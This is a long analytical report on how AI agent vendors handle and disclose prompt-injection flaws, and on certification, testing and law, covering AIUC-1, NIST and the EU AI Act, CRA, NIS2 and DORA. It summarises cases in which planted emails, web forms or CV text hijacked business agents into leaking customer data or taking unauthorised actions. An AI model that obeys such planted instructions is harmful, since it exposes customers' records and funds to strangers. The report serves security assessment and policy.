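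The CVE programme's rules bar vendors from refusing an identifier merely because the product is a cloud service. Vendors still have considerable discretion, and the three vendors have used it differently.

Microsoft announced in June 2024 that it would issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" on the entry for EchoLeak. Flaws that Microsoft considers less serious may go unannounced. In 2025 Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, found that Copilot could summarise a file without leaving an entry in the customer's audit log. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August but rated it "important" instead of "critical", so it issued no CVE and told Korman that it did not plan to inform customers. Companies that use those logs to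 investigate leaks would surely have wanted to know that some entries were missing.

Salesforce can also issue CVEs for its own products, and in 2025 it issued them for five flaws in its industry-specific software. But 三村 found no CVE for SalesBleed, and VentureBeat reported in April that Salesforce had issued neither a CVE nor a specific public advisory for PipeLeak. ServiceNow issued a CVE and an advisory for BodySnatcher. Customers that host their own copies had to install the patch, which gave ServiceNow a practical reason to publish both.

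| Flaw | Product | Report or discovery to fix | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | About five months at most | CVE-2025-32711 |
| ForcedLeak | Salesforce Agentforce | 42 days | None reported |
| BodySnatcher | ServiceNow | 7 days | CVE-2025-12420 |
| Copilot Studio form flaw | Microsoft Copilot Studio | 52 days | CVE-2026-21520 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Not stated; fixed in early June 2026 | CVE-2026-42824 |
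| SalesBleed | Salesforce Agentforce | 78 to 112 days | None |

The fix times aren't fairly comparable across vendors. Replacing a shared credential is simpler than finding every way around a filter, and some researchers count from the day they found a flaw while others count from the day they reported it.

Severity scores are also hard to compare. The scores here use CVSS, a common system that runs from 0 to 10 and doesn't measure how often an attack works. People applying it can disagree. Microsoft scored SearchLeak at 6.5 because the victim had to click a link, while the US National Vulnerability Database judged that the attack needed no user interaction and gave it 7.5. Yet Microsoft also labelled the flaw critical on its own scale, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). EchoLeak has published scores of 9.3 and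 7.5. ForcedLeak's score rose from 9.1 to 9.4, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*.

### The finders' interests

Noma, Zenity, Capsule, Varonis, Cato and AppOmni all sell security products or services. A frightening report with a memorable name is good advertising, and a researcher can make a flaw look worse by giving the test agent more access than most customers would.

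Some readers discount such reports for this reason. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), an Office 365 IT Pros article for Microsoft administrators, expresses an instinctive suspicion of security researchers because so many of their reports are overhyped. But its author found an earlier Zenity report "sobering". Zenity had built a replica of a customer-service agent that Microsoft had promoted as an example, and a single email made the replica reply with customer data from Salesforce.

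A vendor's fix is useful confirmation that an attack was possible, because the vendor would rather the flaw did not exist. It does not show that the attack was likely, and published accounts of these flaws mostly describe successful demonstrations, with little information about how many attempts failed.

They also don't establish that criminals used the flaws. Cato knows of no real attacks using ReLeak, and ThreatCluster found no evidence of any using SearchLeak. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) states that someone exploited the two flaws Capsule found "in practice", but the news accounts describe Capsule's own demonstrations. The absence of known attacks is only mildly reassuring, because a leak that gives the employee no warning might go unnoticed, especially if nobody tells customers to look for it.

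### What earlier tests and certificates missed

Salesforce already had certifications and a security testing programme when these reports arrived. Its latest SOC 3 report for Agentforce covers the entire period from Zenity's first report to the last SalesBleed fix.

The flaws do not show that any auditor made a mistake. An auditor who examined how Salesforce handles outside reports could have found that staff acknowledged Zenity's reports, fixed the flaws and kept proper records, even though a stranger could extract customer data through a web form for part of that time.

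Outsiders can infer less from the flaws about Salesforce's own testing. Its testers may have missed these routes, found some but underestimated the danger, or not had the lead form in scope. The latest penetration test summary that Salesforce offers for Agentforce is dated 30 October 2026, five weeks after Zenity published. The summary omits findings, so a buyer cannot tell from it whether the testers tried to get around the repaired filter.

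Ranking vendors by the number of published flaws would also be wrong. Salesforce and Microsoft have so many customers that researchers get more attention for breaking their products than for breaking a small competitor's.

### Who may test

Researchers can look for flaws most safely when the vendor has invited them to. Many vendors do this through bug bounties, but bounties differ in which flaws they cover and who can take part. In December 2025 Microsoft made critical flaws in all its online services eligible for payment by default. Its Copilot bounty has excluded prompt injections that affect only the person who typed them, which seems reasonable because nobody else is harmed. Salesforce has run its bounty by invitation. OpenAI expanded its programme in March 2026 to cover some abuses of AI as well as ordinary security flaws.

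A vendor must also be able to handle the reports it receives. Salesforce describes an Agentforce agent that reads incoming vulnerability reports and recommends what its security team should do with them. A new submission form requires researchers to supply the details the agent needs. This speeds up the work, but it also means another agent reads text from strangers, including some who are skilled at prompt injection. Salesforce keeps a person in charge of the decisions.

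Customers have some rights to test as well. Microsoft lets them attack their own cloud installations without asking first, provided they follow its published rules and leave other customers alone. ServiceNow's standard security terms have been stricter: a customer could request one penetration test a year, on a copy not used for live work, after signing a separate agreement. Annual testing is too infrequent for an agent whose model may change several times a year.

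Other contract terms limit who may test a product and what they may publish. Salesforce's main subscription agreement has long barred direct competitors from using its services without written consent, which could be a problem for a security firm whose products overlap with Salesforce's. Some software licences forbid customers to publish benchmark results without the vendor's permission. Lawyers call these terms DeWitt clauses, after the computer scientist David DeWitt, whose database tests displeased Oracle in the 1980s. An attack success rate for a named agent could count as a benchmark result under such a clause. Bounty rules also commonly forbid publication before a flaw is fixed, and a researcher who accepts them may have to wait a long time if the vendor gives no date for the fix.

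A researcher who breaks such terms risks a lawsuit or, in some countries, prosecution for unauthorised access. A legal safe harbour is a promise or a law that protects people who test in good faith and follow certain rules. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research as computer crime. This policy does not stop a vendor from suing. It was also written for security flaws, so it may not cover research into whether an agent gives harmful or discriminatory answers.

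*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a broader system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct. AI companies would accept reports on a wide range of flaws and protect the people who submit them. A coordination centre would pass each report to every company it might concern, because an attack on one AI system often works on others.

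The history of the image method supports that last proposal. EchoLeak became public on 11 June 2025, and Noma found a similar way to extract data from Agentforce less than seven weeks later. A coordination centre could have sent the first report to Salesforce and other vendors as soon as Microsoft received it, months before publication. But each additional recipient would increase the risk of the attack leaking before it was fixed.

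In January 2026 the bug bounty company HackerOne published a safe harbour for AI research. An organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith research as authorised, refrain from legal action, and exempt researchers from terms of service that would forbid the work. It also agrees to support them if a third party brings a claim. HackerOne earns money from companies that invite outside testing, but the commitments would also be useful to researchers unconnected to its business. Portugal went further in December 2025 by writing a safe harbour into its cybercrime law. Researchers there must report flaws promptly and may not use phishing or other social engineering. It is unclear how the ban on social engineering would apply to a deceptive email written for an AI agent.

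HackerOne's framework covers only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. If an agent's vendor adopted it, researchers still would not have permission to plant text in a customer's live database. They can instead build their own installation and fill it with invented records, as Zenity did with its replica. But that will not show them how much access real companies have given their agents, and only those companies can authorise anyone to find out.

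## Can a certification be built on adversarial testing?

Security researchers choose which agents to attack, so a product with no published flaws may be secure or may have attracted no attention. A certification could address this by requiring regular adversarial tests of every certified product. The best-known attempt is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup that launched publicly in July 2025.

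### The text of the standard

In July 2026, AIUC submitted *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The submission reproduces the standard's controls and its 51 requirements, which are grouped into six domains.

| Domain | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
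| Security | 10 | Test resistance to prompt injection |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful or off-topic output |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | Log what the agent does |
| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyber attacks |

Some requirements are mandatory and others are optional, and which ones apply depends partly on what the agent does. Each requirement has a list of controls, which AIUC divides into core controls ("shoulds") and supplementary ones ("mays").

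Requirement B001 calls for a programme to test the agent's "resilience against adversarial inputs and prompt injection attempts" at least quarterly. The tests might include red teaming, jailbreaks and simulated malicious tool calls. B006 requires safeguards against "actions beyond intended scope and authorized privileges", and D003 requires similar safeguards for tool calls. D004 calls for "expert third-parties to evaluate tool calls in AI systems" at least every three months. *Third-party testing of tool calls*, a page in myctrl.tools' online catalogue of controls, marks D004 as mandatory.

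These requirements are much more specific than anything in SOC 2. For example, a vendor could not satisfy D004 with a penetration test of its login page.

However, the published text sets no pass mark, such as a maximum attack success rate. Vendors are expected to record each test's outcome, assign someone to fix the problems and set deadlines based on severity, but a buyer cannot tell from the standard whether an agent that obeys 5% of planted instructions could be certified. AIUC evidently sees the need for thresholds, because the model assessment it offers the Financial Stability Board includes "acceptance criteria".

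For an accounts-payable agent that can change suppliers' bank details, several of the most useful protections are only supplementary.

| Protection | Requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing for unauthorised tool calls | D004 | Core |
| Limits on the data and services the agent can reach | A003, B006 | Core |
| Rate limits and transaction caps | D003 | Core |
| Human approval of sensitive tool calls | D003 | Supplementary |
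| Separation of duties across systems | A003 | Supplementary |
| Logs of the full chain of an agent's actions | E015 | Supplementary |
| A record of which security duties fall to the vendor and which to the customer | E017 | Supplementary, in an optional requirement |

A vendor could therefore earn the certificate for an agent that changes bank details without asking anyone, if the agent did well enough in the tests. A transaction cap might not help, because changing an account number moves no money until the next payment run.

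B003 also requires vendors to control the public release of technical details, such as system configurations and performance metrics. This may hinder attackers, but a vendor could also cite B003 to justify withholding its attack success rates. None of the 51 requirements obliges a vendor to publish flaws that outside researchers report.

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, reports in *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) that the January 2026 revision added controls for voice agents. Frequent revision lets AIUC respond to new attacks far sooner than the AICPA, whose SOC 2 criteria date from 2017. But two certificates issued six months apart may cover different requirements, so a buyer comparing products needs to know which revision each vendor met.

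### From scoping to certificate

Fieldguide sells software whose AI agents help accounting firms carry out audits. In May 2026 Fieldguide (2026) announced that these agents had earned AIUC-1 certification, with Schellman as the auditor. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes the usual process, which takes most organisations four to eight weeks:

1. Scoping settles which agent the certificate will cover. Schellman says companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, such as those with the most autonomy or the most sensitive data.
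2. AIUC's staff compare the vendor's policies, safeguards and testing procedures with the standard and identify gaps.
3. AIUC's staff help the vendor close those gaps.
4. AIUC tests the agent for weaknesses such as prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact).
5. The auditor examines the evidence and judges whether the vendor conforms to the standard.

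The auditor's report then goes to AIUC, which issues the certificate, according to *AIUC-1 Certification Services* by Sensiba, another audit firm, which has provisional accreditation. So AIUC runs the attacks and makes the final decision, while the auditor mainly reviews evidence. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* explains that BSI, the British standards and certification company, carries out the "Operational Controls Audit", which covers governance, policies, processes and controls. For a buyer, BSI's involvement in a certification does not necessarily mean that BSI attacked the agent.

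The tests used in Fieldguide's case seem relevant to business records. Fieldguide's *What AIUC-1 Certification Means for AI in Audit* explains that the test scenarios run against the deployed system and check whether the agent follows hidden instructions or leaks data between workflows.

The certificate lasts 12 months, and the vendor has to go through technical tests every quarter to keep it. Because a model can change between tests, the standard requires the vendor to name someone to approve important changes, such as a new model, and to run its own tests before releasing them. An outside tester still might not see the new model for almost three months.

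Mindgard found no public procedure or grace period for agents that fail a quarterly test, so it is also unclear whether AIUC would suspend the certificate at once or give the vendor months to fix the problem. If the vendor gets months, a buyer could be relying on a certificate for an agent that AIUC has just hijacked in a test.

### What the number of tests shows

Certified vendors often announce how many tests their agents went through. ElevenLabs' *What is AIUC-1* reports 5,835 tests across 14 risk categories for the company's voice agents. KPMG (2026) reports more than 900 tests for aIQ Capture, an agent platform it developed. KPMG's announcement lists prompt injection among the subjects tested but includes no results.

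Even a perfect score on this many tests would not rule out a failure rate that attackers could exploit. If ElevenLabs' tests were spread evenly, each category had about 417. If the agent passed every test in a category and the tests were independent, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.7% (three divided by 417). If 100 of KPMG's tests were prompt injections and the agent resisted all of them, the upper limit would be about 3%. A criminal can easily send an accounts mailbox several hundred emails, so at either rate some attacks could succeed.

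Where the attacks come from matters more than how many there are. Mindgard describes a library of more than 5,000 scenarios, many of them variations on the same technique. AIUC expands the library every quarter. Human testers also try attacks that a script cannot, such as leading the agent through a series of steps. This combination is sensible, but the published standard does not specify how long the human testers must spend or whether they must adapt their attacks to the agent they are testing. When CAISI's team wrote attacks for a particular model, the success rate rose from 11% to 81%. A vendor that faces much the same library each quarter could also learn to pass it without making its agent much harder to attack in other ways.

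### Adoption

KPMG's August 2026 announcement lists four other certified companies: Fin, which sells a customer service agent; Harvey, which makes software for lawyers; and Cursor and Lovable, which make coding tools. Schellman reports that UiPath, whose software automates office work, has also been through the process. None of these announcements lists Microsoft, Salesforce, ServiceNow or HubSpot as certified, so AIUC-1 has yet to reach some of the most widely used systems of record.

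In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) said that vendors in its STAR registry, a public list of cloud and AI companies' security documents, could add an AIUC-1 "trustmark" to their entries. The Alliance is a non-profit, but it contributes to the standard, so its endorsement is not independent. The Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Fieldguide, Inc* explains what AIUC-1 covers and describes the cycle of quarterly red teaming and annual reviews. The trustmark makes certified vendors easier to find, but a buyer still needs the test results to compare them.

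The partnership with the AICPA, announced in October 2026, could matter more because many buyers already ask for SOC 2 reports. Bramwell reports that the two organisations call their joint certification the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), a guide for accountants, calls it a single assurance offering for AI agents that combines the two existing schemes.

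With the joint offering, buyers don't have to wait for the AICPA's revised SOC 2 criteria. But whether the review is independent depends on who attacks the agent. If AIUC still runs the attacks and issues the AIUC-1 certificate, adding an accountant does little to make the testing more independent. The accountant's opinion is also more useful to buyers if it covers the results of the attacks and not only the controls around the agent.

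### Objections to AIUC-1

The most useful independent review is *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* by Lenny Zeltser, a security executive who teaches at the SANS Institute. Zeltser accepts that AIUC-1 covers risks that other certifications leave out. Two of the review's criticisms also apply to SOC 2: the vendor decides what the certificate covers and chooses the auditor. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so a vendor with several products decides which count as agents, which one to submit, and which tools and data connections are in scope. (AIUC has since proposed a definition, but for the Financial Stability Board's glossary.) Unlike firms that also sell advice, Schellman describes itself as an assessor only, with no "conflicts of interest clouding conclusions", but vendors can still take their business to a more lenient auditor.

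Zeltser's third and most serious objection is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for the agents it has certified. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated. Zack Korman, who discovered the gap in Microsoft Copilot's audit log, has argued that AIUC's structure creates a conflict of interest at every step.

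AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would cost AIUC money. Neely (2026) supports this idea in *AIUC $40m*, written after the company raised $40 million, and argues that an underwriter who prices data leaks and jailbreaks into a premium will discipline companies faster than any framework document.

The strength of this incentive depends on the contracts. According to Mindgard, press reports indicate that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It designs and prices policies for a licensed insurer, which pays the claims. AIUC earns commission, part of which may depend on keeping losses low. If so, AIUC would lose some income in a bad year but would not bear the full cost of a $10 million claim. Meanwhile, each additional policy brings in commission immediately.

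Insurance also gives AIUC no direct reason to be strict with a certified vendor that never buys a policy. When a vendor does buy one, AIUC has that reason only for losses the policy covers. If the policy excluded payments misdirected by prompt injection, AIUC would have no insurance-related reason to test for them carefully. Neely suggests that directors ask who underwrites a vendor's agent and what the policy excludes. The answers would show how far the founders' argument applies to that product.

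The process that Schellman describes also poses a problem of impartiality. AIUC's staff help the vendor fix its gaps and then test the result, and AIUC decides whether to issue the certificate. If the agent fails, that reflects partly on AIUC's own advice. The general ISO rules for certification bodies forbid them to act as consultants on the management systems they certify. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from India's accreditation board, sets out related duties for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. These bodies must document every threat to their impartiality and how they deal with it, and refuse to certify a client when a relationship poses an unacceptable threat.

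A national accreditation body checks that ISO certifiers follow such rules. AIUC itself accredits the auditors for AIUC-1, and Zeltser points out that the standard's authority therefore rests on AIUC alone. BSI advertises three national accreditations on its AIUC-1 page, but all three are for ISO/IEC 42001.

In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance and recommends that financial firms be free to use other frameworks. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence". That warning applies to AIUC-1 too, because a blind spot in AIUC's tests could affect every certified agent at once. Disclosing the conflict of interest does not remove it, but AIUC could reduce it by letting separate organisations run the tests or issue the certificates.

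### Other schemes that involve testing

Few AI certifications combine an audit with required attacks on a particular agent. ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company choose its own tests. The Cloud Security Alliance has a broader set of controls for AI, and its *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tells auditors to verify the results of independent assessments done by someone else, including supporting tests of functionality, performance and security.

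CertAInty, a research project presented by Frischknecht-Gruber (2025), comes closer to examining the technology itself. Its scheme sets objectives for AI systems, such as reliability, fairness and security, and gives technical methods for assessing each. An assessor uses the objectives relevant to the customer's project. This approach could suit a company that wants to examine a model's training data or accuracy as well as its security.

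Common Criteria is a better example to follow for governance, because the laboratory that attacks the product does not decide whether to certify it. However, its evaluations are slow, and the vendor of an AI agent may replace the agent's underlying model before the evaluation ends.

### What the certificate adds to a SOC 2 report

A SOC 2 report describes the vendor's controls. An AIUC-1 certificate usefully adds evidence that people outside the vendor attacked a particular agent, that the attacks included prompt injection and unsafe tool calls, and that more tests should follow every quarter. The testing could also lead a vendor to fix weaknesses it would not otherwise have found, even if buyers never see the details.

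The AIUC-1 certificate does not replace the SOC 2 report. AIUC-1 includes some conventional controls, such as access reviews and vendor checks, but a buyer who wants to know whether the vendor can restore its backups would still consult the SOC 2 report.

A certificate without the test results gives buyers incomplete evidence about attacks. According to Sensiba, the certified company receives an audit report and the technical evaluation results with the certificate, so it can show them to serious buyers. Zeltser advises buyers to check exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data connections the audit covered, and to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test.

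Even full results would cover only the agent as it was tested. AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that a vendor's certification does not show whether a customer has configured the product properly.

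## Which public standards and laws apply to testing and disclosure?

AIUC is a private company, so a vendor can ignore its standard and still sell an agent. Governments can make testing or disclosure compulsory, but few have written rules specifically for AI agents. US federal bodies have mostly issued voluntary guidance. The European Union has binding laws that apply to some business agents, depending on what the agent does, how the vendor delivers it and the customer's industry.

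### NIST's agent initiative

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes standards and guidance but does not regulate companies. In February 2026 it launched a programme on agents through CAISI, the centre behind the hijacking experiment on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three lines of work: voluntary guidelines to inform industry standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' identity and security. The research includes security evaluations meant to inform "consumer comparison", which could help someone choose between two invoice agents. However, the 2025 hijacking competition that CAISI helped to analyse compared models, not finished business products.

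CAISI first sought advice through NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), published in January. CAISI asked about agents that make lasting changes outside their own software, which would include editing a vendor file. It asked how anyone could assess the security of a particular agent, and what documentation a model's developer should give the companies that build agents on it. It also asked which disclosures might create new vulnerabilities if they became mandatory or public, and how the parties could keep such information safe. These are also the right questions for a buyer whose vendor responds to every question about prompt injection with another company's system card.

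According to *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that these threats discourage adoption. Respondents thought the basic principles of cyber security still applied but needed adapting. They suggested that the government offer implementation guidance, help companies share information and promote standards.

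In NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose a project to show how companies can distinguish agents from people, link each agent to the user it acts for, log its actions under its own identity, and track where its input came from. With these controls, a quarterly access review would no longer list an agent under an employee's name, and the log might show that a change to a bank account number began with a supplier's email. The controls would not by themselves prevent the change. Booth and colleagues separately ask for ideas on preventing prompt injection and limiting the damage it causes.

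The paper covers agents inside a company and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. NIST ultimately plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples, which it would build in its laboratory from commercial products. According to Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and the project was still at the planning stage. NIST has since published two blog posts on the subject, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) in August and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October.

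NIST is also adapting its catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, to AI through overlays, each of which selects and adjusts the controls for one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed uses, including single agents and groups of agents. (NIST's newer titles say "super intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence".) When NIST updated the page in October, only the overlay for predictive AI, meaning models that forecast or classify, had a draft outline. In that outline, NIST (2026) assumes that an organisation already has the catalogue's controls for moderate-impact systems.

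The overlays for agents could eventually matter a great deal to vendors, because FedRAMP takes its controls from the same catalogue. But NIST would first have to write the overlays, and FedRAMP would then have to adopt them.

On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI, with a new index for attacks on agents. Comments close on 18 December. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) lists five authors from NIST, the UK AI Security Institute, Northeastern University and ElevenLabs. The taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A shared vocabulary would help buyers see whether two vendors' testers had imitated the same kind of attacker, but it wouldn't establish how many attacks to try or what result is good enough.

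*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) recommends notifying the government and sharing information publicly after an incident. It is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Its definition of a "control incident" excludes actions caused by prompt injection because it counts them as instructed. The definition would therefore not cover an agent that changed a bank account number because of a criminal's email, though it might cover one that renewed a lapsed subscription without permission.

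CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026) reports that Senators Cantwell and Rounds urged the administration in October to mandate AI safety standards and independent testing.

### Federal purchasing rules

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before they use it. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agent that screens applicants for federal jobs would plausibly qualify, but one that enters an agency's invoices probably would not, even if it could misdirect millions of dollars.

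The memorandum binds the agency but lets it choose the tests. If the vendor will not provide access to the model, the agency can test the service by sending it queries. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, directs agencies to negotiate contract terms that let them monitor and evaluate the AI they buy. A vendor may therefore have to cooperate with a federal customer's tests, but the results go to that customer. Agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, but it does not have to include attack success rates.

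A hosted service usually needs FedRAMP authorisation as well. That requires a penetration test, though not one that includes prompt injection.

### False claims about security

American law does much more to punish false security claims than to make vendors disclose test results. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and the FTC has applied it to claims about how well AI works. In 2025 the agency took action against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose text. An agent vendor that advertises 99% resistance to prompt injection would similarly need evidence that the figure holds for the product it sells.

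The FTC has also acted against a certifier, TRUSTe, which paid $200,000 to settle a 2014 complaint. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had failed more than 1,000 times to carry out the yearly recertification it promised. Edelman found TRUSTe's seals on a disproportionate number of untrustworthy sites.

Companies that sell to the government face an additional risk under the False Claims Act, which lets the United States recover up to three times its losses from fraud. In 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina paid $9.8 million, without admitting liability, to settle allegations that it had sold government agencies systems with software vulnerabilities, lacked an adequate product security programme, and falsely claimed to meet cyber security standards. The Justice Department argued that the claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into the systems. If courts accept that view, the government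 could sue a company for falsely claiming to have done a penetration test, even if nothing had been stolen.

Statements on a trust centre can also matter to investors. In 2024 a federal judge let the Securities and Exchange Commission pursue a fraud claim over the security statement on the website of SolarWinds, a software company that Russian spies had hacked. The Commission dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent.

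In each of these cases, the alleged wrong was a specific claim that someone could check against the facts. A vendor therefore takes much less legal risk by saying "we take AI security seriously" than by saying "outside testers attack our agent every quarter". An omission can also be deceptive if it makes another statement misleading, as when a vendor advertises a clean test result without mentioning that the testers never sent the agent an email. So the law gives buyers some protection against invented tests, but it also gives cautious vendors a reason to publish nothing, because a vendor that makes no claim about testing is harder to accuse.

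National courts and authorities enforce an EU directive against misleading advertising between businesses. It too covers vendors' claims and does not require testing.

### Which business agents the EU treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists the sensitive uses that make a system high-risk, and the table applies that list to common business agents.

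| Work the agent does | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Filters or ranks job applicants | Yes | Annex III lists recruitment and selection |
| Evaluates staff, or decides on promotion or dismissal | Yes | Annex III lists decisions about employment and the monitoring of workers |
| Scores individuals' creditworthiness | Yes | Annex III lists credit scoring, except to detect fraud |
| Sets life or health insurance prices for individuals | Yes | Annex III lists this use |
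| Tells employees how much leave they have | Probably not | It does not decide anything about their employment |
| Answers customers' questions and updates their records | Usually not | Annex III does not list ordinary customer service |
| Processes suppliers' invoices | No | Annex III does not list accounting |

A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk category if it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment, for example by converting CVs to a common format. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile individuals, such as an agent that ranks applicants by their personal characteristics.

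Classification depends on the purpose the vendor intends, not on the agent's permissions. For example, the ServiceNow agent that changed salaries in a test might not be high-risk under the Act, because it was intended for routine personnel requests. The accounts-payable agent is a clearer case, since it can send a company's money to a criminal and still fall outside the category. The Act mainly aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, not company funds.

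A customer's use of an agent can also make it high-risk. A company that uses a general-purpose agent to screen applicants takes on the provider's duties under the Act, which would normally fall to the vendor.

### What the AI Act requires of them

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, output or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the vendor must take measures against poisoned training data, leaks of confidential data, and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". A CV with a hidden instruction to approve the candidate fits the last description, although the Act does not use the term "prompt injection".

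Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires testing before a high-risk system goes on the market, against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand. This is stronger than anything in SOC 2, but the vendor chooses the thresholds, and the Act does not set a maximum attack success rate. For most uses in Annex III, including hiring, the vendor also assesses its own compliance without an outside body.

Different readers get different parts of the evidence:

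- The vendor must keep signed and dated test reports in its technical documentation for ten years, and give them to national authorities on request.
- Customers must receive instructions for use. These have to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cyber security against which the vendor tested the system, and any known circumstances that could affect it.
- The public can read an EU database in which vendors must register most high-risk systems in Annex III. For business uses such as hiring, the entry must include the instructions for use.

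Together, the last two provisions come close to a duty to publish. If the instructions must state the tested level of security and also appear in a public database, anyone could look up that level for a hiring agent. However, the Act does not explain what a "level" of cyber security is. A vendor might report the share of injected CVs that changed a ranking. It might instead write that the system meets a named standard, and an applicant or customer would learn very little from that.

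The EU has postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The requirements will apply to a system put on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Agent vendors often replace the underlying model, so it could matter a lot whether that counts as a significant change.

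Since August 2025, the Act has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing for "systemic" risks, such as help with weapons or loss of control over the model. Developers report to the EU's AI Office. Their tests may include hijacking, but they cover the model, not the invoice agent that another company builds on it.

### Installed and hosted software

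The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The reports go to a national cyber security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. Manufacturers must also inform affected users. They must report severe security incidents on a similar timetable, with a month for the final report.

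From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will also have to test their products' security regularly, operate a coordinated disclosure policy, and publish information about the vulnerabilities they fix. The public notice must describe the flaw, its severity and its effects, although the manufacturer can delay it with good reason. This duty covers known flaws, not test results. If a vendor's testers hijacked its agent in 5% of attempts, the vendor would have to decide whether to treat that as a fixed vulnerability, an unfixed one, or normal behaviour for a language model.

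Whether the law covers software depends on how the customer gets it. The law covers a program that the customer installs, such as a coding agent on a laptop or a workflow platform on a company's own server. It also covers "remote data processing", meaning a service that the manufacturer designed, or had designed under its responsibility, and that the product needs to perform one of its functions. If an agent's desktop program sends every task to the vendor's servers, those servers are probably part of the product. A service that customers use only through a web browser is generally outside the law. That would exclude much of the software that holds companies' customer, finance and personnel records. If the vendor also offers a phone app, the law could cover some of the vendor's servers.

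Even for products the law covers, researchers' demonstrations such as ReLeak and SearchLeak would not trigger the 24-hour warning unless attackers also used the flaws. The later duty to publish fixed vulnerabilities would have a greater effect. It could end the silence Korman encountered over Copilot's audit logs, but only for covered products.

Hosted services mostly fall under another law, the NIS2 Directive. It requires medium-sized and large cloud providers to manage security risks and report significant incidents to national authorities and, where appropriate, to customers. The European Commission's 2024 rules under the directive require these providers to have a policy for security testing and document the results. Each provider chooses the type, scope and frequency of its tests based on its own risk assessment, so it could leave out prompt injection.

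The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies regardless of how a company gets its software. It requires anyone who processes personal data to have a procedure for regularly testing their security measures, where appropriate to the risk. A company that lets an agent read customer records therefore has some legal reason to find out whether a stranger can make the agent leak them. If personal data leaks, the company may have to notify the regulator and, when the risk is high, the people affected.

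### Threat-led testing of financial firms

The Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. At least once a year, all but the smallest of these firms must test every system that supports a critical or important function. A bank that uses an agent to approve payments would probably have to include the agent in these tests.

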